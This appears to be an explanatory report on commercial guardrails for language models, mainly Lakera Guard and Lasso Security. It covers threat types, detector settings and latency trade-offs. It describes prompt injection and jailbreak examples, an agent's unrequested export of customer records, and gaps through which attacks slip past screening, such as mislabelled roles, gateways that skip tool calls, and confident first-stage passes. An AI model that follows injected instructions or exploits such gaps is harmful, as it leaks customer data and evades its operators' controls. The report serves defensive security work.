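# Commercial guardrails for language models: threat detection, attack libraries and multi-turn adversarial testing

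## What guardrail products do and which threats they look for

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text. Companies build these models into products such as customer-service desks, search tools and coding assistants. A guardrail is separate software that screens a model's inputs, its outputs or the actions it triggers, and flags or blocks threats. Agent Security Index's directory of these tools, *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), had 17 entries in November 2026. Five were open source or had an open-source edition, and the other twelve were commercial products or cloud services, including Lakera Guard (now called Check Point AI Guardrails) and Lasso Security.

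A language model accepts any text, whereas older software takes only fixed kinds of input. A date field on an order form, for example, rejects anything but a date. Check Point's *Prompt Defense*, part of the manual for the former Lakera Guard, starts from this difference because it lets anyone who can type try to steer the model.

### The path of one request

Take an online shop that sells garden furniture and runs an assistant on its website. A customer asks where an order is, and whether the shop will take back a bench that the customer has already put together. The request then goes through these steps:

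1. The application fetches the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop's developers wrote (answer questions about orders, be polite, promise no refunds). The customer does not see it. The shop trusts this text, so a guardrail has little reason to search it for attacks, though it may check later that the text does not turn up in an answer.
2. The application adds the customer's message. This is the first point where a guardrail can inspect something that a stranger wrote.
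3. The application searches the shop's help pages and adds the returns policy. A guardrail can inspect the retrieved document here.
4. The model receives all of this. It has no order data, so it produces a tool call, a structured request for the application to run another program, in this case a lookup in the order database. A guardrail can inspect the call before the application carries it out.
5. The lookup returns a delivery date, and the application passes it to the model. A guardrail can inspect this tool response too.
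6. The model writes the answer, and a guardrail can inspect it before the customer sees it.

Each tool comes with a short description of its purpose, which the model also receives. Check Point advises customers to screen this description when they add the tool.

Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* describes a setup in which the application calls the guardrail at each user interaction or agent step (an agent is a model that works through tools, often over many steps). The guardrail returns its findings, and the application then blocks the exchange or only logs it. The check can also run in shared infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026), Check Point's checks became generally available on 1 December at the Amazon gateway through which agents reach their tools.

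A company that screens only the customer's message leaves the other four points in the path unscreened, and some of the threats below never appear in that message.

### The threats

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Lakera's *Prompt injection attacks* explains that it works because the model receives the system prompt, the retrieved material and the user's question as a single block of text. Nothing in that block reliably marks which sentences are the developer's instructions and which are material to work on.

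A prompt injection is direct if the user types it, as when a customer tells a furniture shop's assistant to drop its instructions and answer everything in limericks. It is indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. For example, a supplier might hide a line in a product sheet telling any AI model that processes it to call the supplier's bench the best on the market. A customer who then asks about benches has done nothing wrong and has no way of knowing why the assistant gave that answer.

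A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid. For example, if a model has been trained not to write abuse, a customer might try to get around this by asking for a story in which a rude character describes the delivery driver. Vendors distinguish jailbreaks from injections by whose rules the prompt attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's native safety behaviour and an injection as an attack on the developer's instructions. Check Point's definition of a jailbreak covers both kinds of attack. Many real prompts also combine them, and "prompt attack" is the usual name for jailbreaks and injections together.

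Data leakage means that private information reaches someone who should not have it. The shop's assistant might retrieve an old complaint and quote another customer's address from it, or it might reveal its system prompt. Information can also leak through the input. Lakera's *Data Leakage Prevention* includes the case of a company whose own data policy forbids sending customers' details to an outside model provider, so the leak happens when a prompt containing those details is sent, before the model responds.

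Harmful content is text that the company does not want its application to accept or produce, whoever asked for it, such as swearing at a customer whose bench is late. Check Point's *Content Moderation* has seven categories: crime, hate, profanity, sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm. These categories are broad enough that sexual content includes sex education, and violence includes war reports and descriptions of accidents. A newspaper or hospital that turned them all on at high sensitivity would flag much of its ordinary work.

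Dangerous tool use is a threat from the model's actions, even though the text around them may look innocent. Check Point's *Agent Behavior Defense* gives the example of a customer-service user who asks for the status of an order. A tool call that looks up the order is fine. Exporting customer records to an outside address is dangerous, and nothing in the request justifies it. Loading a branding theme is irrelevant but harmless, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail has to check the conversation as well as the call because the same action can be right in one conversation and wrong in another.

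Practitioners rank these threats differently from how incident counts would rank them. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, released a new list for language-model applications. Prompt injection came first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (a model with more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs) third, up from sixth (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). A vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking, and a count of incidents makes up the rest. For the count, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). Prompt injection would have dropped out of the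 top ten if the ranking had used the count alone.

OWASP says few clear cases of injection reach public databases because companies work hard to defend against it. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it or victims rarely noticed, and the databases don't show which explanation is correct.

### Why a harmful question is not by itself a prompt attack

If a customer asks the shop's assistant in plain words how to forge a receipt, a well-trained model will probably decline to help with the fraud. But the question is not a prompt attack by Check Point's definition, because the customer has not tried to override the system prompt or get round the model's training. Check Point's prompt-attack detector (a detector is a guardrail component that looks for one kind of threat) should therefore let the message through, and the crime category of content moderation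 should catch it.

A prompt can also be an injection without being harmful. The demand for limericks is one because it sets the user's instructions against the developer's. Check Point also classifies an attempt to extract a password as an injection, even when the model has no password to give, because the text is meant to displace the model's assigned task.

Some requests are inappropriate for a particular application without being attacks. A joke about clowns is unwelcome from a funeral home's chatbot but welcome from a children's party organiser's, and Check Point leaves such cases to the system prompt and to content rules. The line between these requests and attacks is not sharp. Check Point describes attacks as prompts that intentionally manipulate a model, but it also counts wording that accidentally makes a model misbehave, and a detector can examine only the wording. OWASP's definition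 is even broader, covering any input from a legitimate or malicious user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

A guardrail product's test score is hard to interpret without knowing what the test set contained and which detectors were running. If a test set has 50 attempts to override instructions and 50 plain questions about crimes, a prompt-attack detector that works exactly as Check Point intends would flag only the first 50 and score 50%. With a flawless crime detector also running, the same product would score 100%.

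### Why companies add an outside filter

Model makers already train their models to refuse many requests, but they train one model for everyone, and a funeral home and a party organiser may both be using it. The main benefit of adding a guardrail is control. Each business can set its own policy, meaning the settings that determine which detectors run, on which content and at what sensitivity.

A company can also keep a separate filter when it changes models. Check Point says its product works with any hosted, open-source or custom model, so a company that runs several can apply one set of rules to all of them. It also gets a single log, where security staff can look for users who keep probing or detectors that keep misfiring.

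Guardrail products also try to protect the application's own secrets. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the Future by Protecting Sensitive Data in AI Systems* argues that built-in filters deal with generic risks such as illegal activity and abusive language, while the greater danger lies in customer records, financial projections and other material specific to one company. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has an interest in this conclusion, but the premise is hard to dispute, because a model's maker cannot know which project names a customer wants kept secret. Still, filtering is a weaker remedy than keeping secrets out of the model. Check Point itself advises against giving a model secrets, and OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden context.

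The extra layer makes every request slower and more expensive, and it gives one more system access to the conversation. Check Point's data sheet for AI Guardrails lists prompts, system prompts, tool information and model outputs among the data the product processes.

Because a guardrail can miss attacks, OWASP advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. If the shop's assistant has no tool that exports customer records, no injection can make it export them. Guardrails are still useful, because an assistant needs some permissions to be useful and an attacker could misuse those, but a company should not treat a guardrail as a substitute for tight permissions.

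### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can let an attack through, or it can flag something harmless. Suppose a tester sends it 100 real attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 1,000 harmless messages | 20 | 980 |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the guardrail flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Neither figure is much use without the other, because a program that flagged every message would have a detection rate of 100%, and one that flagged nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero. Products let the customer choose a setting between these extremes. In Check Point's *AI Guardrails*, a stricter setting misses fewer threats but interrupts more innocent users.

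Because attacks are usually rare in live traffic, even a false-positive rate of 2% can mean that most flagged messages are harmless. If the same guardrail handled 100,000 harmless messages and 100 attacks in a week, it would flag 2,000 harmless messages and 90 attacks, so only about one flag in 23 would be real. Whether it is worth the shop blocking 2,000 harmless messages to stop 90 attacks depends on what those attacks could have done.

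### Single messages and whole conversations

A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A single-shot test sends one message in a fresh conversation and scores the reply. A multi-turn test has one objective and spans several turns, with later messages adapted to the replies.

Check Point writes that people generally paste in a jailbreak as their first message, which is the case a single-shot test covers. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide for testers, recommends running single-shot and multi-turn tests separately, because a system that resists single messages may still fail as a conversation goes on. It also recommends sending attacks through the application's normal interface, with the filters in place, rather than straight to the model, which would bypass the guardrail.

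### Lakera and Lasso

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera, which has headquarters in Zurich and San Francisco, in 2021. Its two main products, presented as a pair in Lakera's *The Enterprise Security Platform for GenAI Agents*, were Lakera Guard for live protection and Lakera Red for red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). It also runs Gandalf, a public game in which players attack a language model. On 16 September 2025 the security company Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera and said it expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of that year. Some third-party pages, including Mozilla.ai's *Lakera Guard*, wrongly name Cisco as the buyer. Lakera Guard is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, though its manual is still on Lakera's website and many test reports use the old name.

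Lasso Security is younger and still independent. Elad Schulman, its chief executive, and Ophir Dror, its chief product officer, founded it in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026); the Israeli business site CTech also lists Lior Ziv and Yuval Abadi as founders. The company announced its first $6 million in November 2023, in a round that Entrée Capital led and Samsung Next joined, according to Israel Hayom's *Lasso Security emerges from stealth with $6M seed funding* (2023). It raised another $30 million in September 2026. Lasso Security says it addresses data leakage, model abuse, rogue agents and prompt-based attacks, largely the same threats as Check Point. Its customers include BMW, eToro, Fiverr and the US Department of Homeland Security. Like Lakera, it sells both the services of a team that attacks customers' applications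 and a guardrail that draws on the team's findings.

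## How Lakera Guard screens messages, answers and tool calls

The customer's application calls Lakera Guard through the Guard API, a web address that accepts requests, and is responsible for any blocking. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, part of the manual that Check Point now maintains, describes how a call works.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop has asked a question and the model has written an answer the customer has not yet seen.

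1. The application puts the conversation into a list of messages. Each message has a role, which records where the text came from: system or developer for the company's own instructions, user for the customer, assistant for the model, and tool for whatever a tool returned. Definitions of the tools that the model may use go in a separate list.
2. The application adds a project ID. A project is one use of the guardrail, such as the shop's public assistant, and it has exactly one policy. An internal search tool for staff could be another project with a looser policy. The application can also attach a user ID or an IP address, which helps security staff find a persistent attacker later.
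3. Lakera Guard looks up the project's policy and runs the detectors that the policy lists, in parallel according to Lakera (2025). They raise detections only on the latest exchange, though some use earlier messages as context.
4. Each detector returns a level of confidence that the text contains its kind of threat. Lakera Guard compares this level with the sensitivity that the customer chose in the policy.
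5. The response contains a field called "flagged", which is true or false, and an ID that staff can use to find the request in the logs.
6. The application acts on the verdict. It might block the answer, ask the customer to confirm something, or only make a note for the security team.

Lakera's *Screen content for threats* specifies two additions to the response that the application can request, a breakdown and a payload. The breakdown lists the detectors that ran and what each one found. The payload gives the position of any personal data, profanity or text that matches a pattern the company has defined, so that the application can mask it. Lakera Guard does not rewrite the text, so if a customer has typed an email address, the application has to remove it.

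Redaction only works when the problem is confined to a few characters. A prompt attack has no specific position to redact, so Bifrost, a gateway (software through which a company routes its traffic to models), blocks the message even when the company has chosen redaction, according to its page *Lakera Guard*.

Lakera's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* advises companies that block something not to reveal to a possible attacker that the guardrail detected an attack, and to give helpful guidance to people who set off a rule by accident. An application often can't tell these two groups apart. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, which documents a plug-in for another gateway, describes a reasonable compromise. By default, the customer sees a short refusal in the form of an ordinary reply, and the names of the detectors go only to the logs.

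### Which detectors run on which text

The role of a message determines what Lakera Guard can look for in it. Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* gives the following options.

| Role or field | What it carries | Detectors available |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer messages | The company's own instructions | None |
| User messages | What the customer types | Prompt attacks, harmful content, data leakage, malicious links, custom rules |
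| Assistant messages | The model's answer | Prompt attacks, harmful content, data leakage, malicious links, custom rules |
| Tool calls in assistant messages | The action the model is about to take | Data leakage, Dangerous Deviation, lists of allowed or forbidden tools |
| Tool messages | What a tool returned | Prompt attacks, harmful content, data leakage, malicious links, custom rules |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and parameters of each tool | Prompt attacks |

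A detector runs on a role only if the policy assigns it to that role. An empty breakdown in the logs can therefore mean that no detector ran, but readers could mistake it for a clean result.

Because Lakera Guard skips the trusted system and developer messages, developers have to label messages correctly. Some developers paste the company's instructions and the customer's question into a single user message. Lakera Guard then flags the message because it appears to contain system instructions from a stranger, which is the most common form of attack. In its guide to evaluating the product, Lakera calls this mistake the most common cause of false positives. The opposite mistake, putting untrusted text in a trusted message, is harder to notice. If the shop's application copied a customer's saved delivery note into the system message, Lakera Guard would not screen the note.

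Most of the detectors in the table look for threats described in the previous section, but the link detector simply flags any address outside the million most popular domains on the internet, according to Lakera's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails*. This is meant to stop an injection hidden in a document from making the model give out a phishing link. Popularity is a rough proxy for safety, and a small furniture shop's website may well fall outside the million, in which case the shop has to add its domain to a list of exceptions.

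Customers can also write their own rules by describing in plain language what they want to catch. An AI assistant turns the description into a mix of fixed patterns and rules about meaning. To fix urgent mistakes, customers can list exact phrases that Lakera Guard should always flag or always let through. Check Point recommends these lists only as a stopgap until it corrects the detector, since an exception can open a loophole.

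Tool definitions need a separate check because the model receives them as instructions every time the tool is available, so one malicious definition could influence every conversation. Many definitions come from outside the company, through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Lakera therefore recommends screening a definition when the company adds the tool and again whenever the definition changes. If a legitimate tool sets off the detector, an administrator can exempt it. The exemption lapses when someone edits the tool's name or description, but not when other fields change, so a careful company would review an exempted tool after any update.

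### The customer-records example

Lakera's manual gives a full example of the unrequested export of customer records mentioned in the previous section. An imaginary retailer's system prompt lets the assistant look up orders and answer shipping questions but forbids it to share customer records. The customer asks only about an order, but the model produces a call to the export tool containing a customer's name, bank account number (IBAN) and US social security number, with an outside email address as the destination.

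Before running the tool, the application sends this conversation to Lakera Guard and asks for a breakdown. The example policy runs Dangerous Deviation and data-leakage detection on tool calls. The response contains these lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Flagged: true | At least one detector was confident enough to meet the policy's threshold |
| Detector type: dangerous deviation | The first finding concerns an action the conversation does not justify |
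| Detected: true | This detector found its kind of threat |
| Result: L1, confident | The detector reports its highest level of confidence |
| Message ID: 2 | The problem is in the third message, because the count starts at zero |
| Source: tool call 0 | Within that message, it is the first tool call |
| Reason code: information leakage | A fixed label that other software can use for sorting and alerts |
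| Reason | An explanation for the user: the tool can send data to untrusted destinations, and the call does not seem to be part of the task |
| Agent guidance | Advice for the model: do the task without sending data outside, or ask the user to confirm the destination |
| Developer tips | Advice for the programmer: make sure a user message asks for the action, or turn the detector off for agents that have only harmless tools |
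| Detector type: IBAN | A separate detector found the bank account number in the same call |
| Detector type: US social security number | Another found the social security number |

The guidance for the model is included so that the conversation can continue after a block. The application can refuse to run the export, pass the guidance back to the model and let it try again, so the customer may still find out where the order is.

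The findings are also based on different evidence. The data-leakage detectors recognise particular kinds of number, whatever the purpose of the call. If the model had tried to export purchase histories without such numbers, those detectors might have found nothing, and stopping the export would have depended on Dangerous Deviation.

### How Dangerous Deviation judges a tool call

Dangerous Deviation flags a tool call only if the action is dangerous and nothing in the trusted messages justifies it. Check Point recognises three types of danger:

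- sending or saving sensitive data where it should not go
- widening access, for example by sharing a file publicly or granting someone administrator rights
- deleting or wiping stored resources

Only a system or user message can justify a tool call. A request in a web page or a tool's response never counts, since an attacker may have written it. For instance, sending an email is fine if the user asked the agent to share a report, but the detector should flag the same call if the request came from a poisoned tool response. The detector is also meant to catch a model that invents a task or goes further than the user wanted, so it does not have to find an attack or assume that there was one.

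For this to work, the application has to send the conversation history, with the tool call in the last assistant message. It should also send the tool definitions, because the detector may be worse at judging what a tool can do without them.

Dangerous Deviation treats the user as trustworthy, which suits an assistant working for an employee better than one facing the public. Under Check Point's stated rule, an explicit request from the user is enough to justify a dangerous tool call. If a dishonest customer asked the shop's assistant to email the customer list to an outside address, the detector would let the call pass, and the shop would have to rely on its other detectors and on tight permissions.

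This rule works poorly with another instruction in Lakera's manual, which tells developers to pass reference documents to the Guard API as extra user messages, although a stranger may have written them. If a developer does this while running Dangerous Deviation, outside text enters a role that can justify a tool call. Fetching documents through a tool seems safer, because they then arrive in tool messages, which never count as justification.

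Check Point still labels the detector a beta and has set it to avoid false positives, even if it misses marginal cases. Companies that know exactly which tools an agent needs can use a simpler control. They list the permitted tools, and Lakera Guard flags a call to any other tool, whatever the conversation contains.

### Confidence and sensitivity

Detectors report one of five confidence levels, from L1 (confident) to L5 (unlikely), as Lakera's *Guard Results API Endpoint* sets out. The customer separately chooses a sensitivity for the policy, from L1 to L4. Lakera's *Policies* describes the four settings, and together the two scales work like this:

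| Policy setting | Lakera's description | Results it flags |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Lenient, with very few false positives, if any | Confident |
| L2 | Balanced, with some false positives | Confident or very likely |
| L3 | Stricter, with false positives but very few missed threats | Confident, very likely or likely |
| L4 | Paranoid, with more false positives and very few missed threats, if any | Confident, very likely, likely or less likely |

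If a detector rates a message as "likely" to be an attack, a policy at L3 or L4 flags it and a policy at L1 or L2 lets it through. The levels measure the detector's confidence, not the severity of the threat, so a mild swear word can get the highest confidence level and a subtle attempt to steal data a low one. Lakera describes the levels only in words, and its manual gives no probability for any of them.

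According to Lakera's *Enhanced Breakdown Response* (2026), the ordinary breakdown has included each detector's confidence level since June 2026. Before that, an application had to get confidence levels from a separate results service, which makes no decision. With the levels in the ordinary response, the shop could block confident detections and ask the customer for confirmation in doubtful cases.

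The default sensitivity is L4, the strictest level. If a request has no project ID, Lakera Guard applies a default policy that screens for prompt attacks, harmful content, personal data and unknown links at that level. Lakera warns that this policy will probably flag more than a live application should, and advises evaluators to choose a more representative one. An outside test that omits the project ID will therefore tend to show higher detection and false-positive rates than a test with a more representative policy.

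### Detect mode and Enforce mode

Lakera's *Projects* describes two modes, one of which applies to each project. In Enforce mode, the "flagged" field is true whenever a detector finds a threat at the chosen sensitivity. In Detect mode, the same detectors run and their findings still appear in the breakdown and the logs, but "flagged" is always false. An application that blocks only when that field is true will therefore let everything through, and a tester who looks only at that field would conclude that the product catches nothing. Requests without a project ID always run in Enforce mode.

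Detect mode lets a company see how the guardrail would affect real customers before enforcing it. Lakera suggests starting in this mode, adjusting the policy, then enforcing at L1 and gradually raising the sensitivity. It says about 6,000 representative examples are usually enough to calibrate the detectors and the policy. If a live project starts blocking innocent customers, an administrator can switch it back to Detect mode without changing the application's code, though the change may take a few minutes.

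The Policy Impact Simulator helps customers choose a sensitivity setting. It shows what share of up to 30 days of past traffic each setting would have flagged, broken down by threat type. It cannot show the effect of a detector that was off during that time. The flagging rate alone also doesn't show how many flags were correct, so someone still has to read a sample of them.

### What is public about the detectors

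Check Point says its detectors combine machine learning and language models with rule-based filters, and that it updates the detectors daily. It says only that its prompt-attack detector uses "a variety of methods", and it has not published the detectors' architecture or training sets.

Lakera's *Self-hosting AI Guardrails* lists a server that runs text classifiers on graphics processors as one of the product's parts. A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, such as attack or harmless, and is usually much smaller and faster than a model that writes answers. Lakera's changelog mentions retrained prompt-injection models, a moderation model adjusted because it flagged too much in the weapons category, and better handling of text that contains programming symbols. In one release, Lakera also removed common phrases from a list of text that the product let through.

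Some projects have a second stage, which Check Point must turn on. In this stage, another model reviews each prompt-attack detection before the response goes out. Because it reviews only what the first stage flagged, it can correct false alarms but cannot find attacks that the first stage missed.

In autumn 2025, Lakera introduced a feature that lets the hosted product adjust itself to each application. Lakera says the product learns what the application's normal traffic looks like and changes its flagging criteria accordingly. Two customers with the same policy settings could therefore send the same message and get different verdicts.

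All this makes outside tests hard to repeat. Scores may change within a month, and a new account may get different scores from an established customer's. Testers can at least record which version they tested. Lakera's *API Overview* explains that the response can include a version number, which changes when Lakera updates the code or retrains the detectors. The model type field is less useful because its value has so far always been the same.

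### Where to put the check

Lakera recommends calling the Guard API after the model has written its answer and before the customer sees it. If the guardrail flags the answer, the customer never sees it. One call at this point can cover the question and the answer together, and the detectors have the most context. A company that later wants to screen answers for something new only has to change the policy.

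But by then, an outside model provider may already have received private details in the customer's message, and the shop has paid for an answer it may throw away. To avoid this, a company can make an extra call before the model runs, but every customer then waits longer.

The check on the message can also run while the model is working, which adds little or no delay. But the model has already received the message by then, so the check cannot withhold any of it. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many different models, therefore cannot mask personal data in this mode and returns an error instead.

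The timing matters more for agents, because a tool can do damage before there is a final answer to screen. If the shop's assistant exports the customer records before writing a reply about the order, checking the reply is too late. Lakera therefore recommends a separate call to Guard at every step of an agent's work. The recommendation to wait until after generation makes sense for an ordinary chatbot, but for an agent it has to apply to each output of the model.

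Companies that connect through a gateway may get less screening than this without realising it. By default, the Apache APISIX plug-in screens only the customer's message. Even when it is set to screen answers, it does not send the contents of tool calls to Lakera. A company that turned on Dangerous Deviation in its policy but relied on this plug-in alone would therefore give the detector no tool calls to examine. Bifrost does send standard tool calls, but not images, files or traffic that goes directly between its users and MCP servers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, argues that where a guardrail is placed can affect security as much as its logic. These two gateways support that view, since both use the same Lakera service but send it different content.

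By default, the Apache APISIX plug-in waits five seconds for Lakera Guard to respond and then blocks the request, so the shop's assistant stops working during a Lakera outage. The company can choose to let requests through instead, but the assistant then runs unscreened until the service returns.

### Streamed answers

Many applications stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. This conflicts with the advice to screen an answer before anyone sees it. The most accurate solution is to wait for the whole answer and check it once. Both gateways do this when they block on output, so the customer waits and then receives the answer all at once.

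The alternative is to check the answer repeatedly as it grows. Lakera recommends checking at the end of each sentence, in pieces of at least 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The application can hold back each new piece until it passes, or show the text immediately and remove it if the guardrail flags it. With the second approach, the customer may briefly see something harmful.

A detector that checks unfinished text can also flag a harmless sentence because the rest of it hasn't arrived. Lakera's manual gives the example of a paragraph about hobbies. The first two checks pass, but at the third the text breaks off after "when I have spare time I like to kill", and the guardrail flags it. Then the rest of the sentence arrives, "time by playing video games at home", and the complete text passes. An application that cancelled the answer at the third check would have cut off harmless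 text. Checking whole sentences would have avoided this mistake. Lakera suggests waiting for more text before making a final decision, or accepting some false positives in exchange for speed.

A sentence can also be harmless by itself but become part of a harmful answer when later sentences arrive, after the customer has already received it. Lakera describes holding back each piece as the safest way to handle an answer that is still being generated, because users never see problematic content. Lakera's reason holds only if the problem is detectable by the time the piece is released.

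### Hosted and self-hosted versions

Most of this applies to both versions of the product, but they differ in who handles the data and how quickly the detectors change. In the hosted version, Check Point runs the guardrail and the customer's application sends conversations to it over the internet. Customers can restrict processing to the EU, the United States or Singapore. Lakera's *AI Guardrails Dashboard* states that the service records prompts and answers by default, after masking any personal data it detects. Any it misses would presumably stay in the log. An administrator can turn recording off, but the company then lacks the text it needs to investigate an attack.

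In the self-hosted version, the company runs the guardrail on its own servers, so no conversation has to leave its network. The guardrail can run on machines with no internet connection. The self-hosted API does not require a key, so the company must control access in some other way.

Self-hosting keeps messages private, but it means slower updates and more work for the customer. The hosted detectors change daily, while Check Point promises self-hosted customers new base models at least with every stable release, which it describes as bi-weekly. Customers who want updates sooner can install nightly builds. Check Point calibrates the hosted version automatically for each application, but self-hosted customers have to manage much of that themselves. A bank that cannot let customers' messages leave its own systems may accept this, but its guardrail could be up to a couple of weeks behind on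 new attacks, or longer if its staff are slow to install the releases.

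## Lasso Security and the other commercial guardrails

Lakera Guard's published manual says little about what its detectors are. Lasso Security has published even less, but in September 2026 it described its product's overall structure, which has two engines and a router that divides the work between them.

### LEAP, RAPID and the router

The first engine, LEAP, runs on ordinary server CPUs. Guardrails built on language models usually need GPUs, which cost more. Lasso says this expense leads many companies to screen only part of their AI traffic and accept the risk on the rest.

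Lasso describes LEAP as transformer-free but has not said what LEAP uses instead. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models, and it does a lot of arithmetic for every token. The company says LEAP returns a verdict in under five milliseconds and handles thousands of times as much traffic as existing guardrails. SiliconANGLE points out that these figures come from Lasso's own benchmarks.

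The second engine, RAPID, is a self-hosted model for cases that need judgment. It compares a request with a policy written in plain language. For instance, the furniture shop could write that its assistant may explain the returns policy but must not promise a refund on a bench the customer has already put together. A list of forbidden words could not enforce this rule, because many correct answers also contain the word "refund". Lasso says RAPID costs a small fraction of what a commercial model provider would charge for the same request.

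SiliconANGLE describes a routing layer that chooses an engine for each request. *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a fixed order in which every request goes to LEAP first and the cases that need deeper analysis go on to RAPID. These may be two accounts of the same mechanism. In either case, a fast component has to detect that a particular answer about a bench might break the shop's refund rule, and Lasso has not explained how that works.

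Customers can connect Lasso through a gateway, an API or an SDK. TrueFoundry's *Lasso Security* documents one such gateway and lists two operations. One scores text and returns findings marked "block" or "warn", and the other returns masks or rewritten text. Customers set the policies in Lasso's platform, not in the gateway. LiteLLM's *Lasso Security* describes a connection that attaches an identifier to each conversation so the platform can track which messages belong together.

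### Lasso's earlier figures

In March 2026, Lasso Security was promoting a different engine, a judge model, which is a language model asked to decide whether a text breaks a policy or whether an attack succeeded. On its website, the company claimed verdicts in under 50 milliseconds, 99.8% accuracy and a cost 570 times better than that of cloud providers' guardrails. By September, its chief product officer, Ophir Dror, was saying that having agents oversee other agents is "great, unless you are the one paying the bill".

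The two positions are compatible if the judge was a small model and Dror had large ones in mind. Layering was also not new to the company, since a Lasso Security data sheet from 2024 shows basic, language-processing and language-model classifiers. But the March figures describe the judge and are not results for LEAP.

Lasso's accuracy figures are hard to interpret, even for the judge. Its material gave 99.83% for threat detection, while the Lasso Security home page gave 98.6% in April. The lower figure means about eight times as many errors. Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare, because it counts every correct verdict, including those on harmless messages. In a week with 100,000 harmless messages and 100 attacks, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Cankurt notes in *Lasso Security* that the company's speed and accuracy figures are vendor claims, not independent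 benchmarks.

Lasso has not published a detection rate or a false-positive rate for the new design, or the test set behind its benchmarks. It has also not said what share of requests goes to RAPID, how long RAPID takes, or what makes a case uncertain enough to send there.

Latency figures also depend on what is timed. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a two-stage guardrail that runs on a CPU and a chip specialised for neural networks. Its models took an average of 14 milliseconds of computing time in an offline test, but the live server took 42 milliseconds to answer a request. The two tests used different thresholds for passing a case to the second stage, so overhead may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who is told "under five milliseconds" should ask whether that includes the time to send a request to the guardrail and receive the answer.

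### What routing does to waiting times

Suppose the fast engine takes 5 milliseconds on every request and the judge takes another 500 milliseconds on 2% of them. These figures are illustrative, but 500 milliseconds is realistic for a judge. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and filters web traffic, cites about that delay for Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's open model for classifying unsafe content.

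| Requests | Share | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast engine only | 98% | 5 ms |
| Fast engine, then judge | 2% | 505 ms |
| Average over all requests | 100% | 15 ms |

The average wait is 5 + 0.02 × 500 = 15 milliseconds, but 98% of requests take 5 milliseconds and the other 2% take about half a second. A vendor could truthfully advertise the average, so a buyer should also ask how long the slowest 1% or 2% of requests take.

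The slow cases are more noticeable with agents. If an agent's task involves 20 checks in a row, and each has an independent 2% chance of going to the judge, about a third of tasks will include at least one slow check. The average also depends more on the share of requests the router passes to the judge than on the speed of the fast engine. If that share rose from 2% to 10%, the average would rise from 15 to 55 milliseconds.

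A share of 10% is plausible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a two-stage system against jailbreaks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second. If a first-stage check costs one unit, the average request costs 1.3 units, compared with 3 if the larger model checked everything. When so few requests reach the second stage, the first accounts for most of the cost (77% in this case), which helps explain why Lasso wants to run its first stage on CPUs.

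### Attacks that never reach the judge

The weakness of routing is that attacks the fast engine confidently passes never reach the judge. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100 attacks. The fast engine confidently blocks 70, sends 20 doubtful ones to the judge and confidently passes 10. If the judge catches 18 of its 20, the detection rate is 88%. A perfect judge would raise it only to 90%.

Those ten are likely to be the attacks that resemble ordinary business. A supplier might word a hidden instruction in a product sheet like a routine handling note. A judge that had the shop's policy might detect that the note tries to change how the assistant behaves, but a fast engine that has learned what attacks usually look like may classify the text as safe with high confidence.

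*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the closest published parallel to Lasso's design, a pipeline with a filter for known patterns, then a small classifier on a CPU, then a larger model on a GPU. The classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. The pipeline blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one that scores below 0.35 and sends anything in between to the GPU model. An attack that scores 0.30 therefore gets through without the GPU model checking it.

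Narrowing the middle band reduces GPU calls but lets through more attacks, many of which the GPU model could have caught. In the same work, one of the CPU classifiers and the GPU model had only 23% of their errors in common.

Other designs send everything the first stage flags to a second stage, however confident the first stage is. Lakera Guard's optional second stage and Anthropic's system both work this way. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested this arrangement on contracts that contained hidden instructions, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first stage and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing whatever Haiku flagged. The review cut the flagging rate on a set of harmless control documents from 80% to zero without losing any attack that Haiku had caught. Attacks that Haiku missed still went undetected, because Opus reviewed only what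 Haiku flagged.

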